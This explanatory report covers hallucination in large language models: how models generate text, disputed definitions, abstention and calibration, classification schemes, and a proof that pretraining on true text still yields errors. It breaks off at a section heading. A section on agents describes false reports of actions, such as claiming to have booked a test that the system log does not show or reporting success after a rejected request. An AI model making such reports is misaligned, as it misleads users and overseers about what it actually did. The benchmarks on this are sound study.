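# Hallucination in large language models: types, causes and abstention as a safeguard

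## What a hallucination is and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Most of what they write is fluent and much of it is correct, but they sometimes produce false statements in the same confident tone as the rest. Researchers call such output a hallucination. One proposed safeguard is abstention, in which the model says "I don't know" or asks for missing information instead of giving an unreliable answer.

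Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that on 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it said was traded on the New York Stock Exchange, though the initials of that name are not PGGB. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The Production Guild of Great Britain uses the initials, and the paper's diagram of the problem shows its name beside "I don't know" and an invented expansion. An older Claude model also got it wrong. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Kalai, records that its answers included the Pacific Gas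 and Electric Company and a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau" that does not exist.

### From a question to a sentence

DeepSeek's sentence "PGGB stands for Perfect Guard Group Buy" illustrates how a model produces such text. Before the model runs, a small program called a tokenizer splits the user's question into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer ones, and punctuation marks. A rare string like "PGGB" might become two tokens, "PG" and "GB". The model itself is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes the tokens so far and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

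Suppose the reply has got as far as "PGGB stands for". To keep the arithmetic small, suppose also that only three continuations are possible, and that the network gives "Perfect" a probability of 0.5, "Production" 0.3 and "Polynomial" 0.2. (The figures are invented.) The system picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text to get the next token. The probability of a whole sentence is therefore a product of these steps:

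p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". Nothing in this loop consults a register of acronyms. Some chatbots can also run a web search, which adds the text of the pages to the input, but the reply still comes out of the same loop.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and have it predict each next token. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, puts the pretraining text of fairly small open models at 2 to 15 trillion tokens; the whole of Wikipedia comes to about 6 billion. After each batch of predictions, an optimization procedure nudges the parameters so as to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token to which the network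 had given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it had given 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss falls as the network's probabilities come to match the text. Whether the text is true plays no direct part: as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the statements in it carry no true-or-false labels, and the network sees only examples of fluent language. (Even a body of text without a single error leaves a pretrained model prone to falsehoods, for statistical reasons that a later section sets out.)

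Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text in a likely way. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which covers all the later stages. They train the model on example answers and on human judgements of which of two replies is better, and they use reinforcement learning to raise the probability of replies that earn a high score. Post-training adjusts the same parameters as pretraining, so it also shifts probabilities. If a base model gives "I don't know" almost no chance after a question about PGGB, post-training can raise that chance. Horokh and Rizzo list reducing hallucinations among the important goals of post-training.

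The parameters no longer change when a user types a question. A procedure called decoding picks each token from the computed probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, here "Perfect". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Production" would come up about three times in ten. Developers usually adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, T. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the chance of "Perfect" rises from 50% to about 66%, and as T approaches zero sampling turns into greedy decoding. Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, none of them correct.

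### Two disputes over the definition

The word "hallucination" originally had a positive meaning. In image processing, according to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, it described programs that sharpened blurred photographs of faces by adding detail missing from the input, which was what users wanted. Brunello writes that machine translation researchers then used it for output that reads well in the target language but is unfaithful to the source sentence. With chatbots, the word spread to nearly every kind of false output, and no single definition is generally accepted. The sections that follow define a hallucination as fluent output that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by the material supplied to the model, though both halves of this definition are disputed.

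The words "presented as fact" concern confidence. Horokh and Rizzo's lecture notes have no such condition and define a hallucination as "false information that a language model outputs". By that definition, "I'm not sure, but perhaps it is the Perfect Guard Group Buy" is a hallucination too. Kalai and colleagues write of "confident, plausible falsehoods", and Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that confidence should be a strict requirement. They reason that plausibility no longer distinguishes hallucinations from other output, since nearly all output of current models is fluent. They also consider a falsehood stated flatly riskier than a hedged one, because its wording doesn't prompt the reader to look it up. They audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only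 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed first authors, and although the sample was small, 23 of the 24 who answered thought that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, while only 4 reported having done so in their own work.

Kim and colleagues call a reply confident if it contains no explicit expression of uncertainty, even if the model assigned its tokens low probabilities. Their formal labels apply to a question, after they have tried many rewordings of it, rather than to a single reply. If every answer is wrong but at least one expresses uncertainty, they label the question a case of uncertainty. A model might therefore give a confident but false answer to the original question and not be counted as hallucinating, because it answered "I don't know" to a reworded prompt that invited that answer. It seems better to judge the reply that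 the user actually sees, since the person who asked the original question still received a false answer.

The other dispute is about statements that may be true but have no support in the source. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) discusses a program whose input describes a restaurant as Italian and cheap. The program writes that it is "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", though the input does not mention vegetarian food. If hallucination means output that does not follow from the input, this is one, even if the restaurant is vegetarian. If it means false output, deciding whether this is one requires checking whether the restaurant is vegetarian.

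Either rule runs into trouble when applied alone. In a pilot study of computer-written advertisements, van Deemter's team found added details that a reader could infer from the input with high probability, and it was unclear whether these should count as hallucinations. They also found claims such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", which no input supports but which could not be refuted in court, and they encouraged their annotators to accept them. An open question like the one about PGGB has no source text to compare the answer with, so the test has to be truth in the world. Van Deemter doubts that anyone can always apply that test objectively to something like a political essay.

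A practical solution is to state in advance what the output will be checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a paper from December 2025, proposes that anyone who uses the term "hallucination" specify the reference world, the inputs visible to the model, and a policy for which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes a rule that resolves the vegetarian restaurant example. The detail is a hallucination if the reference is the supplied description, but if the reference is the actual restaurant, whether it is a hallucination depends on the menu. The definition adopted here covers both cases, and the classification schemes in the next section are largely based on the difference between them.

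A literally true statement can also mislead. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, cites a computer-written basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would call any statement a hallucination if it leads the reader to a false belief. He also objects to yes-or-no labels in general, because some errors do much more harm than others. For example, wrongly reporting in a medical consultation summary that the patient was vomiting is serious, but the same mistake about the patient's wife probably is not.

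Some writers prefer a different word to "hallucination". The US standards body NIST uses "confabulation", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), borrowing the clinical term for false memories that fill a gap without intent to deceive. But researchers define that term in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as a random seed, while Kim and colleagues reserve it for questions that a model gets wrong under every rewording. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit", arguing in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world, even when its output is true. Fisher (2024), in *Large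 language models and their big bullshit potential*, replies that models can bullshit but don't have to if they have suitable guardrails.

### Abstention, expressed doubt and safety refusal

OpenAI sorts responses to a question with one right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, and considers errors worse than abstentions. Abstention here means a reply that withholds a substantive answer because that answer would be unreliable. If a user asks what PGGB stands for, a model can abstain by replying "I don't know what PGGB stands for" or "In what context did you come across it?"

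Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on the subject, give three grounds on which a model should abstain:

- The question is defective. It may be ambiguous or incomplete, it may come with too little context or with sources that contradict each other, or it may ask for something that nobody could know.
- The model lacks the knowledge, so that its answer has a high probability of being wrong.
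- Human values forbid an answer, for instance because it would endanger someone or breach their privacy. Wen and colleagues also put requests for the model's personal opinions here.

They turn the three grounds into a rule. One function scores how answerable the question is, a second scores the model's confidence in its draft answer, and a third scores how well the question and draft accord with human values, each from 0 to 1. If any score is 0, the system abstains fully, and if all are 1, it answers. Otherwise, the designer chooses how to combine the scores, for example by averaging them and setting a cut-off. The grounds can overlap. A question about PGGB without context is ambiguous, since several bodies might share the initials, and a model may also have no reliable information about it.

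In the sections that follow, "abstention" means declining to answer because the question is defective or the model lacks the knowledge, since only these two grounds bear on hallucination. Wen and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include refusals to give harmful instructions and expressions of uncertainty. A safety refusal, such as declining to explain how to make a poison, often concerns something the model could describe correctly. A model that refuses many such requests may still invent an answer to every question about obscure acronyms, and a count that pools both kinds of refusal would hide this.

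Expressed doubt differs from abstention because the user still gets an answer, along with how likely it is to be right, in words or numbers. If a model replies "Possibly the Production Guild of Great Britain, but I'm only about 40% sure", the user has something to look up, and a researcher can check both the answer and the 40%. Wen and colleagues would call some replies of this sort partial abstention. In practice, expressed doubt and abstention can be hard to tell apart, since a reply can open with "I can't answer that" and then guess.

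### Calibration

To check a figure like that 40%, researchers borrow the idea of calibration from weather forecasting. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of those days, and overconfident if it rains on only four in ten. The check should cover hundreds of days, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see exactly seven wet days out of ten only about 27% of the time.

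Forecasts must be checked separately at each level of confidence. Suppose the forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on five days and a 20% chance on five others, and it rains on three of the first five and two of the rest. The average forecast is 50%, which matches the half of all days on which it rains. But it rains on only 60% of the days with an 80% forecast, and on 40% of the days with a 20% forecast. Kalai and colleagues credit the statistician Dawid with the stricter requirement that, for every value of t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days with a forecast of t.

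A language model is well calibrated if about seven in ten of the claims it assigns 70% confidence are right. That confidence can be computed from the token probabilities or stated in the reply, and a model may be well calibrated by one measure and badly by the other. Calibration is distinct from accuracy. In a town where it rains every other day, a forecaster can announce a 50% chance of rain each morning and be perfectly calibrated while telling residents nothing new. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", whereas a model with some knowledge of Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

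Calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. If a model states ten claims as fact, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 70%, about three will be false, and the reader has no way to tell which. The confidence estimate helps only if the model expresses its doubt to the reader or the system uses the estimate to decide when to abstain.

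## How hallucinations are classified

Researchers sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with, by why the model erred, and even by where the output falls on a mathematical map of meaning. One output can get a different label from each scheme. To compare them, take a made-up letter from a hospital clinic to a family doctor:

> Mrs Hale attended the clinic on 4 March with high blood pressure. I have started her on lisinopril, 10 mg once a day. Please check her kidney function with a blood test two weeks after this visit.

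Suppose that the letter is accurate and that Mrs Hale's kidneys are healthy. A language model might produce any of these six outputs:

- Changed dose: asked for a summary, the model writes, "Mrs Hale now takes lisinopril, 20 mg once a day."
- Added diagnosis: the summary reads, "Mrs Hale has high blood pressure and kidney disease."
- True addition: the summary reads, "Mrs Hale now takes lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor." The drug does belong to that class, but the letter doesn't mention it.
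- Invented reference: asked for published evidence on the treatment, the model cites a 2019 trial by "Harlow and Pettifer" that never took place.
- Ignored instruction: asked to translate the letter into Spanish, the model summarizes it accurately in English.
- Self-contradiction: "The blood test is due two weeks after 4 March, on 18 March. Mrs Hale should therefore book it for 28 March."

### Intrinsic and extrinsic

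The oldest of these schemes comes from research on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, took 500 BBC articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from neural networks and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators then marked every phrase that the article did not support. A phrase was an intrinsic hallucination if it misrepresented material from the article, and an extrinsic one if it brought in material that nobody could infer from the article. Hallucinations turned up in more than 70% of the summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. (The systems are long obsolete, but the vocabulary has stayed.)

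The remaining extrinsic phrases were true. For example, one article on a London mayoral election did not give the year, and both the journalist and one of the programs correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues called these phrases factual hallucinations and thought them acceptable where they improve a summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this. The statement that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor is another example. It might be welcome in a leaflet for Mrs Hale but out of place in a record of what the clinic wrote.

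*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines intrinsic output as output that contradicts the source, and extrinsic output as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and which may be true. Most later papers quote these definitions, which differ slightly from those of Maynez and colleagues (2020), as the added diagnosis shows. The letter mentions kidneys, and the model misrepresented a routine blood test as a disease, so Maynez and colleagues would probably call the error intrinsic. Under Ji and colleagues' definitions it is extrinsic, because nothing in the letter rules out kidney disease.

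They also found that the "source" varied with the task. In summarization it is the document, and in dialogue it may be the conversation so far. In question answering research, it was often world knowledge. Treating world knowledge as a source added factual accuracy to a scheme designed to compare two texts, which led to much of the later confusion.

### Factuality and faithfulness

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) treats factuality errors as a separate category from faithfulness errors, since open questions come with no source text. A factuality error conflicts with real-world facts or can't be verified against them, while a faithfulness error departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text, or the rest of the model's own output.

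"A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models" divides factuality errors into contradictions and fabrications. A contradiction gets a known fact wrong, either by naming the wrong entity (Thomas Edison as inventor of the telephone) or by stating the wrong relation (Edison as inventor of the light bulb, which he only improved). A fabrication can't be checked against known facts, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Fabrications also include overclaims, such as the statement that the tower is widely recognized as the origin of green architecture. The distinction isn't sharp, since the Parisian tiger could equally be classed as a contradiction of what is known about zoology.

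Faithfulness errors come in three kinds:

- Instruction inconsistency: asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model answers that it is Paris.
- Context inconsistency: the supplied text places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary moves it to the mountains.
- Logical inconsistency: the model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

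The reply about Paris and the English summary of Mrs Hale's letter are both true. "Failure to follow instructions" describes them better than "hallucination", which means fluent output that is false or unsupported.

An output can belong to both main categories. The changed dose conflicts with the letter and is false, because Mrs Hale takes 10 mg. If the clinic had mistyped the dose in the letter and she actually took 20 mg, the same output would be unfaithful but correct. The scheme remains in use despite such overlaps, for instance in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

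### A second meaning of "extrinsic"

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, returned to the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefined them. Yejin Bang, Ziwei Ji and Pascale Fung had also worked on the 2022 survey. An extrinsic hallucination is now output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. An intrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the input, which now includes statements that the input merely fails to support.

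Neither definition depends on whether the output is true in the world. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo, although by late 2024 the right answer was Paris. They count the reply as a factuality problem and not as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. They criticize Huang's scheme for mixing the two, because abstention can prevent fabrication, whereas correcting an outdated answer requires new information. The distinction is useful to developers, but the user is misinformed either way, so the definition in this report counts both as hallucinations.

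The table applies the three schemes to the six outputs. Where a scheme doesn't settle a case, the label is the nearest fit.

| Output | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed dose | Intrinsic | Context inconsistency and factual contradiction | Intrinsic |
| Added diagnosis | Extrinsic | Context inconsistency and factual contradiction | Intrinsic |
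| True addition | Extrinsic | Context inconsistency, if additions count | Intrinsic |
| Invented reference | Extrinsic | Factual fabrication | Extrinsic |
| Ignored instruction | No clear place | Instruction inconsistency | Intrinsic, if the instruction counts as input |
| Self-contradiction | Intrinsic, because 28 March conflicts with the letter | Logical inconsistency | Intrinsic |

The true addition shows that the two meanings of "extrinsic" are incompatible. "An ACE inhibitor" is extrinsic by the 2022 definition because the letter doesn't contain it, but it can't be extrinsic by the 2025 definition because any large body of training text will support it. Other papers add further variants. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with "training data or reality", so the Tokyo answer counts as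 extrinsic again. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), which uses the factuality and faithfulness labels, counts even a true statement as a hallucination if no training example supports it, so a lucky guess would qualify. Detection research such as *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has adopted the *HalluLens* definition.

The 2025 definition is also hard to apply, because outsiders can seldom search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, so they check short answers against its articles. For questions beyond the training data, they invent names for species, medicines, shops and products, and confirm that nothing with those names exists. One prompt asks about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. These are sensible substitutes, but checking an answer against Wikipedia is also how one would test whether it is true. *How Do Uncertainty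 Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes the Wikipedia assumption as a documented approximation and warns that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures.

Published hallucination rates depend on which type is measured. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave wrong answers to 45% of the short Wikipedia questions it attempted, treated 42% of the nonexistent things it was asked about as real, and wrote summaries inconsistent with the news article in 1.5% of cases. These hallucination rates are not interchangeable. Rates of extrinsic hallucination under the 2022 and 2025 definitions are not comparable either, because the 2022 definition also counts true additions.

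Even within a single test, a model's hallucination rate depends on whether wrong answers are counted as a share of attempted questions or of all questions. On the Wikipedia questions, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers in 48% of its attempts, close to GPT-4o's 45%. But it declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so wrong answers came to about 8% of all questions for the Llama model and 43% for GPT-4o. Declining so often also meant that the Llama model answered only 9% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

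### Lacking the fact, or having it and still erring

Suppose a doctor asks a model which class of drug lisinopril belongs to, and it wrongly replies "beta blocker". The answer is a factual contradiction in Huang's scheme whether the model never learned the right class or learned it and failed to produce it. The remedy may depend on which happened. A model that never learned the class needs to look it up or abstain, while one that did might answer correctly if someone asked differently.

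Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, call the two cases HK− (hallucination without knowledge) and HK+ (hallucination with knowledge). To tell them apart, they put each question to a model six times after three solved examples, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They conclude that the model lacks the fact if the right answer never appears, and that it has the fact if the right answer appears all six times. They set aside questions that the model answers correctly one to five times.

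The known questions are then asked again in altered prompts. The mildest is an instruction to be entirely factual and precise. Another is written in the voice of an invented persona. A third, full of typing errors, describes a weak student called Bob who only needs to pass a hard test. The harshest puts three wrongly answered questions before the real one. Any error at this stage counts as HK+, a hallucination on a question whose answer the model knows.

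Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters made such errors on 4% to 24% of the questions they had reliably answered before. The wrongly answered questions caused the most errors, but even the request to be factual led to errors on 4% to 12%. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B had answered that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but switched to the Arctic fox.

To test whether the distinction matters for correcting errors, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text. The instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the HK+ errors, depending on the model and prompt, and about 3% at most of the HK− errors. Part of that gap comes from how they selected the questions. The model had answered each HK+ question correctly in one prompt and wrongly in another, so almost any change of prompt would probably restore some right answers.

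*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), offers a better check using steering, which directly alters the network's internal activity while it answers. Steering can bring out a stored fact but can't supply a missing one. It reduced HK+ errors by up to 22% and HK− errors by less than 8%.

Evidence from much larger models suggests that failed recall has become the bigger problem, at least for facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. They gave each model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question added at the end. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They counted it as known only if the model was right more than half the time on each of four ordinary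 questions, two of which asked about the fact in reverse. For example, a direct question asks where Oasis played their first gig, and a reversed one asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without intermediate reasoning. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they had not known directly. The size of the gap is partly due to the definitions, since a fact counts as "stored" if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but as "known" only if it succeeds at four out of four. A passage that leads up to a fact may also help a model guess it. Still, given this result, it is unsafe to assume that a model that answers wrongly has not stored the fact.

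*HACK* adds the model's certainty as a second dimension, which gives four types:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

In certainty misalignment, a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence even though it has the information to answer correctly. This makes it the most difficult type of hallucination for safeguards that rely on confidence. Simhi and colleagues found such cases in both base models and models trained to follow instructions. Some existing methods for reducing hallucinations did well on average but disproportionately badly on these cases.

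Of the six outputs about Mrs Hale, the changed dose is the closest to an error despite knowledge, though the model had the fact in its input rather than its parameters. The true addition is not a failure of knowledge. The invented reference and the added diagnosis concern things the model could not have known, since the trial never took place and the letter is the only information about this patient. These experiments use short factual questions, so they don't cover the ignored instruction or the self-contradiction, which are failures to carry out a task.

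### A geometric classification

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) sorts hallucinations by how they appear to a detector whose only input is text. The detector uses an embedding model, a separate neural network that turns a passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages that use similar words in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions, so the angle between two vectors measures how much the passages differ in topic.

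The paper distinguishes unfaithfulness, where the answer stays near the question and doesn't move towards the supplied text; confabulation, where it lands far from any plausible answer; and factual error, where it lands in the right region with a wrong detail. Marín detects unfaithfulness with a ratio of angles θ between the response r, the question q and the context c:

SGI = θ(r, q) / θ(r, c)

A ratio above 1 means that the response is closer to the supplied text than to the question. On 10,000 questions from HaluEval, a dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote the false answers on request, the ratio reached an average AUROC of 0.81 across five embedding models. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

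When there is no supplied text, the method subtracts the question's vector from the answer's to get a direction. It averages these directions over many question-and-answer pairs known to be correct, then scores a new answer by how closely its own direction matches the average. This worked well when the average came from the same kind of data as the test, with an AUROC of 0.99 on HaluEval's questions, 0.76 on TruthfulQA (a set of common misconceptions) and 0.68 on HaluEval's dialogues. When Marín took the average from one set and tested on another, the mean AUROC fell to 0.50, which is chance. The average directions of the three sets were almost at right angles to each other. The sets, which the paper calls "domains", differ in format and construction as well as in subject.

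According to Marín, the detector had learned how a model writes when told to fabricate, a style that changes from one set to the next. To test this, Marín wrote false answers by hand to 142 questions on finance, medicine and law, for example that FDIC, the US deposit insurer, stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control". A single average direction now reached 0.96, with little loss between subjects. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written all the correct answers in this set, so the detector may have been distinguishing human from machine prose. Marín's explanation also fits TruthfulQA poorly, because people wrote its false answers.

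The paper concludes that a detector of this type can't find factual errors, because embeddings record which words occur together and not whether a sentence is true. The argument is convincing for Marín's example, in which "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" get similar vectors. The measurement behind it is less convincing, because the AUROC of 0.48 on TruthfulQA is for the plain angle between question and answer, and the direction method had reached 0.76 on the same benchmark.

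The chance-level result is a good reason to distrust a detector tested on only one kind of question, though the problem may be partly fixable. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* found that many other geometric detectors also do worse when the subject changes, for example from mathematics to history, and that a simple rescaling step raised AUROC by 34 points on mixed subjects.

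On this map, the invented trial would count as confabulation. The changed dose is harder to classify, because replacing "10 mg" with "20 mg" barely changes the wording. Marín suggests that supplying a source turns a factual error into detectable unfaithfulness, but a summary with one wrong digit would probably still be very close to the source letter on the map.

### False reports by agents

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a booking system, to carry out a task over many steps. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) extends the term "hallucination" to fabricated or misjudged behaviour at any stage of this process. For example, the family doctor might tell an agent to arrange Mrs Hale's blood test, and the agent might reply, "I have booked the test for 18 March," when the booking system's log contains no request.

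*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business software, defines an action hallucination as a claim to have done something that doesn't appear in the record. In an outcome hallucination, the agent sends a request, the system rejects it, and the agent reports success anyway. A state hallucination describes something that doesn't exist, such as a file that nobody created. The benchmark also has labels for invented identifiers and for functions that a tool doesn't have.

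*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) applies the term to the actions themselves. It counts an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of earlier steps or what the agent currently observes, and treats such actions as a subset of wrong actions. For example, pressing a button that isn't on the screen would count. The false booking report fits the older categories, since it is false about the world and conflicts with the log in the agent's input. Anyone who can see the log can easily check the report, but the doctor usually sees only the reply.

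### Which types abstention can prevent

Abstention can prevent an error only if something signals the problem before the reply is sent. That signal might be a passage missing from the source, a low confidence estimate, or one of the internal signals of unfamiliarity described in a later section. Withholding the answer must also be better than correcting it, and it often isn't when the right answer is already in the letter.

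| Type | Could abstention prevent it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the source (changed dose) | Yes, but it is the wrong remedy | The letter gives the dose, so the model should reread it |
| Unsupported addition (added diagnosis) | Yes, for that detail | The model can leave the diagnosis out, or say that the letter gives none |
| True addition (ACE inhibitor) | Yes, at a cost | The reader loses correct information; saying that it comes from outside the letter would be enough |
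| Invented reference or entity | Yes | There is no right answer to give, so "I know of no such trial" is the best reply |
| Ignored instruction | Rarely | The model has done the wrong task; a question back helps only if the request was unclear |
| Self-contradiction | In part | Comparing the two dates would expose the error, but would usually allow a correction too |
| Fact missing from the model | Yes | This is the central case for abstention, provided that the model's confidence is low |
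| Fact present, low certainty | Yes, at a cost | Doubt can trigger abstention, but more reasoning might recover the answer |
| Fact present, high certainty | Rarely | There is no sign of doubt to act on |
| Outdated fact or common misconception | Rarely | The training data support the wrong answer; a question that is plainly about recent events is an exception |
| False report of an action | Yes | The agent can say that it has no confirmation of the booking, and the log can settle the matter |

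## Why pretraining on true text still produces falsehoods

Training text contains mistakes, but removing all of them would not stop language models from inventing answers. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model pretrained only on true statements should still produce false ones, and they derived a lower limit on how often. The proof appeared in a 2025 preprint and then, with different theorem numbers, in *Nature* in May 2026. Theorem numbers here follow the *Nature* version.

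The proof can't cover every model, because some never err. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites sentences from an error-free training text. A model whose probabilities exactly matched those of true text would not err either, but it would need a prohibitive amount of training data. The argument is that a model that predicts new text from the same source well, which is the aim of pretraining, will be none of these.

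### Writing a statement and checking one

The proof compares the task of writing true statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is true. A model that reliably writes true statements should also be able to tell true statements from false ones, so a model that is bad at telling them apart must also write false statements.

The plausible statements of some kind, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 1 April" and the same sentence with every other date, can be divided into valid statements, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" belongs to V. The training text has a distribution p, where p(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn training example is the statement x. Since the text contains no errors, the total probability of E under p is zero. The model has its own distribution, p̂ ("p-hat"). Its generative error rate, err, is the total probability of E under p̂, which is the probability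 that a statement the model generates is false.

In the checking task, someone flips a coin. On heads, they draw a statement from the training distribution, so it is true. On tails, they pick one of the false statements, each with equal probability. The checker then labels the statement "valid" or "error". Kalai and colleagues call this the is-it-valid problem and write err_iiv for the share of statements labeled wrongly. Labeling at random gives an err_iiv of 0.5.

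Any language model can serve as the checker, because it computes a probability for every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and to label it an error otherwise. With 364 wrong dates for one person, the cut-off is 1/364, or about 0.27%. Theorem 1 then relates the two error rates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

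Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a checker can make. One is accepting a false statement, which happens when the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The coin-flip test presents any particular false statement with probability 1/(2|E|), because the coin calls for a false statement half the time and each one is then drawn with probability 1/|E|. Each accepted falsehood therefore adds 1/(2|E|) to the rate of checking errors and more than twice that to the rate of writing errors.

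The checker may also reject a true statement because the model assigns it a probability of 1/|E| or less. Twice the rate of these mistakes equals the share of the training text at or below this cut-off. The share of the model's own output there must be the same to within δ. Very little of that output can be true, because it includes at most |V| valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of no more than |V|/|E|. The rest of the output at or below the cut-off is false. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

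Suppose, for example, that the training distribution always gives Mia's correct birthday and never abstains. V then contains two statements, the correct date and "I don't know". The ratio |V|/|E| is 2/364, or 0.0055.

- A model that knows the date checks perfectly, so err_iiv is 0 and the theorem imposes no errors.
- A model that knows nothing gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off. It rejects everything, including the right date, so err_iiv is 0.5. No output and no training text lies above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The theorem requires an error rate of at least 0.9945, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 0.9973.
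- A model that always answers "I don't know" also rejects the right date, so err_iiv is again 0.5. But all of its output lies above the cut-off and none of the training text does, so δ is 1 and the limit disappears.

The third model avoids error only by having a large δ. The argument therefore depends on whether pretraining permits one.

Theorem 2 extends the result to models that respond to prompts. The only change in the formula is that |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt.

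### Why training keeps δ small

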